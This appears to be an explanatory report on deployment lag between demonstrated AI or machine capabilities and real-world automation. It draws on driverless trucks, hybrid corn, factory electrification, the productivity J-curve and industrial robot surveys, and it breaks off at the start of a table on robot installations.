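# How Long AI Capabilities Take to Become Real-World Automation

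## What is deployment lag, and how is it measured?

Deployment lag is the time between the first proof that a machine can do a task and the point at which machines do that task in ordinary work. The proof usually comes from a test or trial, which establishes a demonstrated capability, meaning a task that a system can do at a stated success rate. Deployed automation means that a system does the task in everyday production and people no longer do it. In between, engineers have to turn a prototype into a product and customers have to reorganize their work around it, often with a regulator's permission. Economists have measured such intervals since at least the 1950s, at first for farm technology. Interest has revived with artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems gain new abilities within months, and forecasts of their economic effects depend heavily on how quickly employers adopt them.

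Trucking gives an idea of how wide the gap can be. In December 2021, a heavy truck with nobody aboard drove 80 miles at night from a railyard in Tucson, Arizona, to a distribution centre in Phoenix without human intervention. According to TTNews' *TuSimple Logs First No-Human Road Test*, a lead vehicle scouted the road about five miles ahead, another followed half a mile behind, ready to step in, and several unmarked police vehicles came along. TuSimple, the truck's developer, called the trip the first of its kind on open public roads.

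Aurora Innovation, the leading American self-driving truck company, had 25 trucks in operation by late July 2026 and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, its chief executive told analysts in TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The United States had 2,235,100 heavy-truck drivers in 2024, according to federal figures in O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends*, or about 89,000 for every Aurora truck. A self-driving truck needs no sleep and can cover more ground than a human driver. But even if each truck did the work of three people, the fleet would do only about 0.003% of the country's heavy-truck driving.

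Some of those 25 trucks may not count as deployed automation. Aurora began commercial runs with empty cabs in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs of Paccar trucks, and in July 2026 Paccar still had no plan to remove drivers. Only a handful of the 25 were newer trucks from a different maker, so much of the fleet may still have had a person on board.

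### Choosing the two dates

A new technology passes roughly five milestones: a demonstration, a product on sale, the first use in production, adoption by half of its eventual users, and saturation, when nearly all of its eventual users have adopted it. The milestones can occur in a different order. Aurora started hauling freight with its own driverless trucks in 2025 but expects to start selling trucks to customers only in 2027. Counting from the Tucson run, the lag for driverless trucks is about three and a half years to first production use and five or more to a product on sale. Nobody knows how long it will take for half of eventual users to adopt them.

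The date of a "demonstration" depends on which result counts as one. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robots for the research group Epoch AI, lists three grades of laboratory result (early research, significant limits, validated) before pilot deployment and production deployment. One of its validated cases is a humanoid robot that sorted packages for an hour of uncut video at a claimed 95% accuracy, roughly four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain knew of no workplace that used it for this. Measuring from the first partial demonstration of a skill gives a much longer lag than measuring from a validated result like this one.

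People can keep changing how they use a technology after everyone owns it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan describes four stages of AI development and use: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. His example starts with language models, followed by an AI code editor, then individuals building simple apps with it, and finally people using extremely personalized software. Everyone could own the editor long before that last stage.

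The much older case of hybrid corn, for which most of the dates are known, shows more clearly how widely the possible answers vary. Hybrid corn is seed from crosses between genetically unlike plants, and it yielded about 15 to 20% more than the older open-pollinated kind. The dates below come from economist Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), which traces the seed's spread across the United States.

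| Milestone | Parts of Iowa | Parts of Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding method known (the "double cross") | 1918 | 1918 |
| Good local seed available | early 1930s | mid-1940s |
| 10% of corn acreage | 1936 | after 1948 |
| Saturation | close to 100% by 1959 | still rising in 1959, towards 70–80% |

The length of the lag depends on the start and end points chosen. Hybrid seed reached 10% of acreage 18 years after the breeding method was developed in Iowa, and more than 30 years after in Alabama. Once good seed was available, reaching 10% took perhaps five years in either state. Alabama's farmers were therefore not as slow as the 30-year figure suggests, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and did so late for the South. Measured from the method to saturation, the Southern lag had passed 40 years and had not yet ended.

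Estimates of AI deployment lag are hard to compare when they start from different events. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that coding assistants reached widespread adoption within one to four years of release, and that healthcare AI often needs three to five more years after it matches human diagnostic accuracy in research. The first period starts when a product goes on sale, while the second starts at a research result, before regulators have approved anything. It is also unclear in both cases what share of users counts as "widespread".

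### The diffusion curve

Once a product is available, its spread tends to trace an S. Growth is slow at first, fastest near the middle and slow again towards the end. Griliches found this shape almost everywhere for hybrid corn, and also for combines, corn pickers and balers. Three years before, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, had fitted a standard formula for it, the logistic curve, state by state:

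share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here share(t) is the percentage of potential users who have adopted by time t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling, the percentage at which adoption levels off. The midpoint t0 is the date when the share reaches half of K. The speed r, expressed per year, determines how steeply the curve climbs. Griliches used a start date instead of a midpoint, but either date can be calculated from the other once r is known.

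In the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) derivation of the formula, adoption grows at a rate proportional to the share that has already adopted multiplied by the share that will adopt but hasn't yet. This can be read as imitation. Growth is slow early on because there are few users to copy, and it slows again near the ceiling because hardly anyone is left to copy them.

How long does the main part of the climb take? Write s for the fraction of the ceiling reached, so that s = share/K. Rearranging the formula gives

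ln(s / (1 − s)) = r(t − t0)

The left side is ln(1/9), or −2.197, at 10% of the ceiling and ln(9), or +2.197, at 90%. The difference, 4.394, equals r times the number of years between the two points, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/r years. This agrees with Griliches's rule of thumb that a speed of 1.00 carries acreage from 12% to 88% in four years, since the same steps give 2 × ln(88/12), or 3.98 years.

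Suppose a company demonstrates a warehouse robot and starts selling it six years later. Suppose also that 60% of warehouses will eventually buy one, and that in the formula r is 0.44 and the midpoint falls ten years after the first sale. Adoption then takes about ten years (4.39/0.44) to climb from 6% of warehouses, five years after the first sale, to 54%. Measured from the demonstration, the lag is 6 years to the first sale, 16 years to half of eventual users, and 21 years to 90% of eventual users. The lag to half of *all* warehouses is nearly 20 years. Adoption never reaches 90% of all warehouses, because 40% will never buy the robot.

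A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the first few years of data on any technology is mostly guessing at the ceiling, K. If the same robot had a ceiling of 30% and a midpoint about a year and a half earlier, its curve would be at 2.5% three years after launch, compared with 2.6% for the original. Hardly any survey would detect that difference. By year 10 the curves would be at 20% and 30%, and the original would eventually level off at twice the height of the other.

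In practice, ceilings also change over time. Griliches expected his to shift with better hybrids and better markets for corn, though a constant ceiling fitted most areas well. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared the fixed curve with a version that allows for a flexible ceiling, changes in the technology and users who give it up. The last of these already matters for driverless trucks, at least at the small scale of one company. Aurora ran 10 trucks in December 2025, then cut the fleet in early 2026 while it tested new routes and prepared new hardware, according to TTNews' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026).

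### What an adoption figure counts

All of this assumes that "share" has one clear meaning, and in published figures it often does not.

The measured lag depends on whether adoption means any use or intensive use. Almost no Iowa farmer planted a whole corn crop with hybrid seed on the first try, so the percentage of farmers who had tried it ran ahead of the percentage of acreage planted with it. Both percentages are fair measures of adoption, but they reach their midpoints in different years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same dispute over AI, in which people who expect slow diffusion object to counting user sign-ups and want to count deep economic integration instead.

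Adoption can be measured by the share of firms that use a technology or by the share of workers employed at those firms, and the two can differ. Small and medium enterprises employ 60% of the world's workers, according to a figure used by Bengio and colleagues. In a hypothetical economy with the same split, ten large firms employ 4,000 people and 990 small ones employ 6,000. If all the large firms adopt a technology and none of the small ones do, the share of firms adopting is 1% and the employment-weighted share is 40%. The employment-weighted share is usually the better guide to economic weight, but it can overstate use because it counts every worker at an adopting firm, including those who never use the technology.

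Deployment can mean augmentation, where a person still does the task with a system's help, or automation, where the system does the task without a person. The distinction is hard to apply when only some steps are automated. Rivière and Denain describe how Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from containers on its own, but only after an employee brings it to the right spot. Asking whether a firm uses robots or AI, yes or no, doesn't show which steps still need a person, which is what matters most for understanding the effect on jobs.

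Adoption also differs from measured productivity. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports modest effects of generative AI in labour-force surveys and administrative records, but larger ones in experiments and online freelancing data. The review attributes this difference to the time firms need to reorganise and make complementary investments. That is plausible, though the same pattern would appear if experimenters had tended to pick tasks that suit AI. Asking users does not settle the question, because their sense of how much AI helps them may not match its actual economic effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites work by the AI evaluation group METR on this point.

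### Failures and unfinished lags

Historians of technology mostly write about things that caught on, so an average lag taken from their cases leaves out demonstrations that led nowhere. In trucking, the roboticist Chris Paxton's list of failed and stalled efforts includes Waymo and Uber, which abandoned self-driving trucks; Locomation and Starsky Robotics, which shut down; and TuSimple, the company behind the 2021 run, which later retreated from the United States. Aurora, by contrast, had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). An analyst in 2040 who timed only the companies that succeeded would have a sample of one or two.

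Lags that have not yet ended cause a related problem. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that engineers demonstrated ten technologies in 2015, and that by 2026 three of them had reached half of their eventual users, after 5, 7 and 9 years. The average of the finished lags is 7 years. But the other seven lags have already lasted 11 years, so the median for all ten is at least 11. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Their solution also works here, which is to keep the unfinished cases in the sample and record each as "at least 11 years". This method cannot distinguish slow technologies from ones that will never be widely adopted.

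Both of these errors make lags look too short. Hindsight can make them look too long, because once a technology has succeeded, people look for its ancestors and generally find some. Griliches noted that the idea behind hybrid corn, that a cross can outgrow both its parents, goes back to Darwin and earlier. Measuring from Darwin's time lengthens the lag in Iowa from under two decades to more than half a century, even though farmers adopted the corn no later.

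### Takeoff speed and warning time

The debate about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects, depends on measurements of deployment lag. Some writers measure takeoff speed by capability and others by economic output, and the two measures differ in large part because of this lag. If it is long, AI systems could outperform people at most tasks for years before the effect is visible in economic growth figures. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that the lag will shrink because partly automated work speeds up the next round of adoption.

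Warning time is the period between when people recognise a dangerous capability and when it can do large-scale harm. A long deployment lag extends this period if the harm requires wide deployment, as it would if the danger came from machines running much of the economy. It gives little protection if one user with access to the system could cause the harm. Governments have to decide when to regulate without knowing how long the lag will be. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules that assume rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak for the risks when they arrive.

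## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

Published estimates of how long a technology takes to spread range from a few years to more than a century. Researchers choose different start and end points and count different things, such as acres, firms, countries or job advertisements.

### Farms and firms

Griliches's study of hybrid corn, which covers the early 1930s to the late 1950s, mainly explains why some districts adopted the seed faster than others. He attributed most of the difference to profit. Hybrid seed raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so it added the most bushels where yields were already high. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more from switching. Profit also helped determine how widely farmers eventually used the seed. In the dry western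 parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30 to 60% of acreage because the seed was unprofitable on the poorer land.

Rural sociologists had instead explained adoption by farmers' education, personality and social standing. Griliches conceded that the two accounts were hard to separate, since poor people in the United States tended to live where the corn was also poor. But farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt were not especially poor, and they were also slow to adopt.

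A 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield followed 12 innovations in coal mining, railways, brewing, and iron and steel, most of which required expensive new equipment. Nine of the 12 took more than ten years to spread to all the large firms, according to the National Academies' *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*. Innovations took about eight years on average to reach half of the large firms, with a range from under one year to 15. Firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and slower when it required a larger investment.

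Mansfield measured from first commercial use and looked only at large firms, which tend to adopt sooner than small ones. Enos found in 1962 that an average of 14 years passed between invention and first application. Adding this to Mansfield's average gives about 22 years from invention to use by half of the large firms. This is only a rough guide because the two studies covered different samples of inventions.

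### Countries and cities

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives a much longer figure, an average of 45 years from a technology's invention to its first adoption in a country. The paper covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and MRI scanners, in 166 countries, with data from 1820 to 2003. The average does not measure the time to wide use, and it is a poor guide to the United States or Britain, which adopted technologies much sooner than the rest of the world.

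Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these first adoption dates from the shape of later growth, rather than looking them up in historical records. In their model, growth is steep just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If Argentina's fleet of powered merchant ships was still growing steeply when the American fleet's growth had flattened, Argentina must have started later. Using this method, they date the adoption of these ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina and 1959 in Nigeria.

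It can also go badly wrong. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs had an estimated adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented. They dropped these. Among the 836 estimates they kept, the mean lag was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. With a spread that wide, the average is not much use for predicting the lag for any one technology.

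Later studies with the same approach found similar average lags. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the lag at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) puts it at 41 years for 31 technologies. Both also estimate how heavily countries use a technology once it has arrived. The 2026 study estimates that developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that a technology's spread no longer follows the logistic formula for an S-shaped curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses it.

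Technologies can also spread slowly within a rich country. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) searched patents for phrases that had not existed before 1970 and identified 1,286 technologies, among them smartphones, machine learning and hybrid cars. They then found the same phrases in 51 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. Jobs that involve a new technology start out concentrated in a few cities. The researchers' measure of this concentration fell by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology took off in patents, which implies that the jobs take more than 50 years to spread fully.

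The 50-year figure is an extrapolation, because the oldest of these technologies took off after 1976 and nobody has yet observed the full spread. It also describes where employers hire rather than how many of them use the technology. Kalyani and colleagues found that much of the spread came from less skilled jobs that use a technology, while the research and production jobs stayed close to where it began. Use may therefore spread faster than the figure suggests.

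### How factories went electric

Firms can take decades to adopt a technology that is plainly better. The best-known explanation comes from the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* describes the electrification of American factories. In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and a repair to it could stop everyone's work. Owners placed machines where the shaft could drive them, regardless of the order of the work.

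At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. This saved some fuel and changed little else. Group drive came next, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. One cluster could stop while the others ran, and friction wasted less power. The shafts and belts disappeared only with unit drive, which put a motor on each machine.

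Factories that no longer had to support heavy shafting could then have a single storey and a light roof, with machines arranged in the order the work was done. To get the full benefit, an owner needed new drives, wiring and a floor plan, usually a new building, and architects and engineers who had learned to design one.

An owner with a sound steam-era factory had good reason to put off replacing it with an electric one. Suppose the old factory costs $100 per unit of output to run, and a new electric one would cost $85 to run plus $25 to pay for the building. Switching early would lose the owner $10 per unit. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so the old design would cost $125 per unit and the electric one $110, and the newcomer goes electric at once. In David's account, the new electric plants appeared early in fast-growing industries such as tobacco, transport equipment and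 electrical machinery, which needed new factories anyway.

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove factory machinery, and they didn't pass half until around 1920. American manufacturing productivity sped up in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first stations opened, with annual growth about five percentage points higher than in the decade before. David linked roughly half of that increase to the growth in electric motors, but the exact share is uncertain because the link is a statistical association and factories were changing in other ways at the time.

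Reorganisation mattered as much in the 1980s. General Motors' highly automated factory in Hamtramck, Michigan, ran at about half its planned capacity. The plant the company shared with Toyota in Fremont, California, had only modest automation but used Toyota's way of organising work, and it met its targets. Managers told the National Academies panel that the reorganisation they needed for computer-aided manufacturing saved as much money as the equipment did. The panel added that firms could have reorganised without the equipment, which would mean that some of the gains people credit to a technology come from better management.

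### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding of this kind can lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that adopts a major technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and redesigned products, and official statistics miss most of this investment.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new system. When they return to their old jobs, the firm makes 10% more than before because its work has been redesigned.

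| Period | Goods made | Unrecorded investment | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each of years 1 and 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 onwards | $11 million | none | $110,000 | $110,000 |

In the first two years, the ten workers develop a better way of working, but their pay is counted as an ordinary cost, so measured productivity falls by 10% even though the firm is no less productive. From year 3, measured productivity is too high. The firm now earns a return on $2 million of know-how that was never recorded as capital, so the whole extra $1 million a year is counted as greater efficiency. If the know-how has to bring in 25% a year to cover its upkeep and financing, half of that $1 million is the return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured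 productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from how much extra stock market value came with each dollar of recorded investment. Including the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. But high share prices can also reflect monopoly profits or investors' optimism, in which case the method overestimates the hidden investment.

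Another weakness of the J-curve as a guide to the present is that low productivity early on is not evidence of gains to come. A firm that has wasted two years on a useless system shows the same dip as one about to prosper. Economists have since looked for the later rise in productivity as well as the dip, including in American plants that use AI.

### Have the lags become shorter?

The wait for a technology's first use in a country has clearly become shorter. In Comin and Hobijn's data, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years sooner for every decade later that it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Fink and colleagues' estimates run up to more recent technologies:

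| Technology | Start of the clock | Average lag to a country's adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | invention, 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | invention, 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | first silicon cell, 1954 | 56 years |
| Mobile phone | invention, 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric car | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | invention, 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile network | commercial launch, 2009 | 2 years |

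The lower rows exaggerate the change. The lag for 4G starts when a finished product went on sale, whereas the lag for solar power starts with a laboratory device. The 4G data also count people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Because the data end in 2023, they cannot include a lag longer than 14 years. Fink and colleagues report that lags have fallen much faster for technologies invented after 1990, but the only such technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network. The fall in lag from the telephone to the mobile phone is more convincing, since both lags start at the invention and the mobile phone estimate draws on 71 countries.

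There is less evidence that firms within a country have become faster at adopting new technologies. In 1966, Mansfield found little or no sign that diffusion had sped up since the Second World War. Kalyani and colleagues found that technologies from the computer age spread slowly across American cities.

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's intellectual property agency, gives existing networks as a major reason that new technologies now reach their first users sooner. The telegraph and the car needed about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. News of inventions also travels faster than it did by post. Waits are still long for technologies that need their own infrastructure or have to suit local conditions. Genetically modified crops take 16.5 years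 on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Rules can also affect how quickly crops spread once they are on sale. Modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa, a difference WIPO attributes partly to simpler approval in South Africa.

Software should spread faster than motors did, for several reasons. Stokey (2021) points out in *Technology diffusion* that many technologies arrive inside new equipment made specially for them. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy a new motor to get a better one, and this is still true of industrial robots. A software developer can improve the product for every customer overnight. Software is also cheap to try, and a firm that dislikes it can cancel. Iowa's farmers could similarly test hybrid seed on a few acres first.

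These advantages mostly affect delivery and first use, but the slow part of electrification was rearranging the factory. Employees who use AI within an unchanged routine are in much the same position as the owner who bolted an electric motor to the old shaft. The AI developer Anthropic has seen signs of this among its business customers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) suggests that for complex tasks, some firms may first have to modernise their data and reorganise, at considerable cost, to give the model the information it needs.

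Still, rearranging an office around AI could well take less than the 40 years that factories needed, because data and procedures are easier to change than buildings. A firm can change them one department at a time and run the old version alongside the new. The change could take much less time if AI does part of the redesign, as some researchers expect.

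## How far have industrial robots spread, and how fast?

Industrial robots are the nearest precedent for a machine that can take over many different human tasks, and factories have used them for 65 years. Analysts have counted robots since the 1970s, and more recently statistical agencies have asked individual plants whether they own one. In most of these counts, a robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually an arm, that moves in several directions and works at least partly without a person, so a computer-controlled lathe doesn't qualify.

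### The first robots and the first forecasts

In 1954 the American inventor George Devol developed a mechanical arm that could store a series of movements and repeat them, according to the chronology in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981). In 1961 Unimation, a company built on Devol's patents, installed the first commercial robot, in the car industry. Unimation had almost no competitors and had sold only 200 robots by 1970, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Programmable Automation Industries* (1984).

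By the end of 1981 American factories had nearly 5,500 robots. Six firms, three of them in the car industry, owned almost 30% of those in use at the start of that year. American producers shipped 443 robots to domestic customers in 1979 and about 2,700 in 1983, but they lost money throughout, partly because each customer needed so much help to get a robot working. Analysts still expected the market for all programmable automation, of which robots were a small part, to grow from under $5 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress.

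Ayres and Miller tried to forecast how many jobs robots could replace, instead of robot sales. They asked firms what percentage of the work in each factory occupation a robot could do, and got 16 responses. On average, the firms thought that existing robots could do 27% of welders' jobs, and that robots with rudimentary senses could do 49%. Extrapolating from metalworking to the rest of manufacturing, Ayres and Miller estimated that existing types could eventually replace about one million of America's eight million factory operatives, and that robots with senses could replace three million. They expected this to take at least twenty years. They also thought more sophisticated robots could conceivably replace almost all manufacturing operatives by 2025.

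That last forecast was far too high. In 2019, plants without robots still employed about three-quarters of American manufacturing workers, according to figures in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023). The forecast of one to three million jobs is harder to check because plants don't report how many jobs their robots took over. Ayres and Miller had asked what robots would be able to do, and the answers didn't show how many plants would want to buy one.

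### Japan's lead

Sweden had the most robots per factory worker until 1980, and Japan overtook it in 1981. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987), a study from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, used data from 1974 to 1985 to estimate how many years other countries were behind Japan. Tani excluded hand-operated manipulators and machines with one fixed sequence of movements from Japan's figures because most other countries did not count them as robots.

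On a logarithmic scale the countries' curves were roughly parallel. Tani fitted one equation to Japan and five others:

log₁₀(robots per thousand workers) = A + bᵢ + a·t

Here t is the year, a is the growth rate that all six countries share, and bᵢ is the gap between country i and Japan, whose own b is zero. Dividing b by a turns a gap in robots into a gap in years. For the United States b was −0.7285 and a was 0.1675, which puts American factories 4.3 years behind. West Germany trailed by 4.9 years, Italy by 5.8, France by 6.3 and Britain by 7.5. (The paper's summary gives a slightly different range, 4.4 to 7.8 years.)

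The American lag behind Japan in robots per worker grew from less than one year in 1974 to more than five years in 1985. In 1974 the United States had more robots than Japan, 1,200 against 1,000, and only slightly fewer per worker. By 1985 it had 1.04 robots per thousand workers, a level Japan had passed between 1979 and 1980. This lag compares two countries and does not measure how long robots take to spread from the first plant in a country to most of its plants.

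Tani's shared growth rate works out at 47% a year, and it did not last. Japan had 93,000 robots in 1985 and at that pace would have had 5 million by about 1995. The world reached 5 million in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. West Germany had about 12 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 1985. Germany now has 469, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). That is about 40 times as many per worker in 40 years, or growth of around 10% a year, though borders and counting methods have changed.

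### What share of plants have a robot?

Robots per worker can rise because more plants buy robots or because the same plants buy more of them. Telling the two apart requires a survey of plants. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) reports the results of one and also quotes an American figure for 1988 from Dinlersoz and Wolf. The Spanish figure below comes from *Automation, trade and multinational activity* (Stapleton and Webb, 2021), and the later American figures come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

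| Country and year | Plants or firms counted | What counts as having robots | Share with robots | Their share of manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1988 | Plants in five manufacturing industries | Uses pick-and-place robots | 7.7% | not given |
| US, 2018 | Manufacturing plants large enough to receive a survey form | Has robots, bought some or spent money on them | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| US, 2019 | As in 2018 | As in 2018 | 11.1% | 25.7% |
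| Germany, 2018 | Manufacturing plants of all sizes | Has at least one robot | 8.2% | about 30% |
| Spain, 2014 | Sampled manufacturing firms with more than 10 employees | Uses robots | 33% | 64% |

The American rows can't be read as one series because the surveys covered different robots and plants. The 1988 survey asked about one kind of robot in five industries, so its 7.7% can't serve as a starting point for manufacturing as a whole. The 2018 and 2019 surveys covered every manufacturing industry but left out the smallest plants, which number about 187,000, nearly two-thirds of the total. The 9.8% and 11.1% describe the other 102,000.

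For 2022 the Census Bureau moved its robot questions to the Economic Census, a five-yearly count of employer businesses. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) uses the same definition of a plant with robots as Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Manufactures Industrial Robotic Equipment*, which covers 2018 to 2021. But the 2022 count also includes small plants, which lowers the share with robots even if no plant has changed. Suppose that 11.1% of the 102,000 larger plants have robots and 3% of the 187,000 smaller ones do. The share for all plants would then be 5.9%, about half the 2019 figure, and comparing the two would wrongly suggest a steep fall in robot use. In addition, only 60% of plants responded in 2022, and the bureau labels the results experimental.

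Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the answers that some single-plant firms gave to two Census Bureau surveys, and a significant share appeared inconsistent. Only one form had detailed instructions on which equipment to include, and the two surveys covered different periods.

Spain's 33% is high mainly because its survey overrepresents large firms. The survey goes to every manufacturing firm with more than 200 employees but only to some of the smaller ones, and firms that use robots tend to be large because of the cost. Sample makeup also made a large difference in the German survey, where 14.5% of manufacturers had robots before Deng and colleagues weighted the sample to match the real mix of plants, and 8.2% did afterward. Countries look more alike when their surveys cover more similar populations. Across the whole economy, 1.55% of German plants used robots in 2018, and an American survey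 of the same year found that 1.3% of firms outside farming did.

### The German plant survey

Germany is a good place to look for wide adoption because it makes robots and has more of them per worker than any country except South Korea and Singapore. Deng and colleagues used the IAB Establishment Panel, an annual survey that reaches nearly 16,000 plants out of some 2 million employers. In 2019, plants were asked whether they had used robots between 2014 and 2018, how many they had each year, and what kind. The questionnaire explained how robots differ from ordinary computer-controlled machine tools. Of the 15,307 plants in the data, 616 had used robots.

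Most German plants had no robots in 2018, even in the industries that used them most. The share of plants with at least one robot was highest in plastics (25.6%) and motor vehicles (24.3%), followed by 12.7% in basic metals, 11.3% in machinery and 5.9% in food. But plants that used robots employed about 30% of manufacturing workers.

Among plants that used robots, the top 5% owned 52% of the total stock. In manufacturing, the median user had two robots, while the top 10% averaged 40 and the top 2% averaged 141. The largest fleets were mostly in the car industry, but ownership was similarly concentrated within almost every other manufacturing industry.

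Yet adoption was growing quickly for a technology of that age. The share of manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.16% in 2014 to 8.22% in 2018, and in the motor vehicle industry it rose from 16.9% to 24.3%. Outside manufacturing, it rose from 0.51% to 0.94%. Only two plants in the sample gave up all their robots.

### A rough estimate of the lag

The two German shares are enough to work out a speed for the logistic curve, provided one assumes a ceiling. If every manufacturing plant will eventually have a robot, the ceiling is 100% and the calculation is

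2014: ln(0.0516 / 0.9484) = −2.911

2018: ln(0.0822 / 0.9178) = −2.413

r = (2.911 − 2.413) / 4 = 0.125 per year

At that speed, robots would take about 35 years (4.39/0.125) to spread from 10% to 90% of plants, starting around 2020 and ending around 2055.

If only 30% of plants will ever find a robot worth having, we divide each share by 0.30, which puts German manufacturing at 17% of its ceiling in 2014 and 27% in 2018. The speed is then 0.149, and the climb takes about 29 years.

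Neither number deserves much confidence. Two points always fit a logistic curve perfectly, so the data cannot show whether the curve is the right one. The ceiling is also a guess, as it usually is with early data, because curves with different ceilings are close together at first. Even in 2026, the two curves would be at 20% and 17% of plants.

The starting share is shaky as well. Nobody asked these plants about robots in 2014. Deng and colleagues took the plants that had robots in 2018, calculated what fraction of them reported already having some in 2014, and multiplied the 2018 share by that fraction. Plants that closed in between are missing, and the rest had to remember. Of the 184 plants that adopted robots during the period, 77 gave 2018 as the year, more than twice as many as gave 2017. That could be a real surge, or people may simply recall recent purchases better. Small errors of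 this kind matter a great deal:

| Ceiling | Share in 2014 | Speed r, per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Half of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.16% (as estimated) | 0.125 | 35 | about 2037 |
| 30% | 5.16% (as estimated) | 0.149 | 29 | about 2025 |
| 100% | 4.5% (hypothetical) | 0.161 | 27 | about 2033 |
| 100% | 6.0% (hypothetical) | 0.085 | 52 | about 2046 |

An error of less than one percentage point in the 2014 share can move the answer from 35 years to 27 or 52.

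Other records help show whether 35 years is plausible. With a 100% ceiling, the same calculation for the German motor vehicle industry gives 39 years. The American rise from 9.8% to 11.1% gives 32, though a change over a single year could be mostly noise. Spain's survey ran from 1990 to 2016, much longer than the others, and Stapleton and Webb report that the share of firms using robots roughly doubled in that time. If it went from about 17% to 33%, the full rise would take well over a century with a 100% ceiling, and about 60 years with a 40% ceiling. The Spanish sample leans towards large firms, which may already have been well along their own adoption curve by 1990. Still, the Spanish record suggests that four years of fast adoption in Germany may overstate the long-run speed.

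The 35 years also leave out the slow start. Counting from the first installation in 1961, robots would have taken nearly 60 years to reach 10% of Germany's manufacturing plants, and would take about 76 to reach half. The 1961 machine was arguably a different product, however. The first robot run by a minicomputer went on sale in 1974, and counting from then shortens both figures by 13 years. Future robots may differ just as much from today's, and if they can learn tasks instead of following a program, both the speed of adoption and its upper limit could change.

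### Why installations can double while most plants have none

Robot sales give a very different impression from the plant surveys. Factories worldwide installed 254,000 robots in 2015 and 603,000 in 2025, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026), an article on IFR's latest annual report. The country figures below also come from IFR, as reported in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (Li, 2026) for the United States, Japan and Germany, and in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (Xinhua, 2026) for the rest.

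| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
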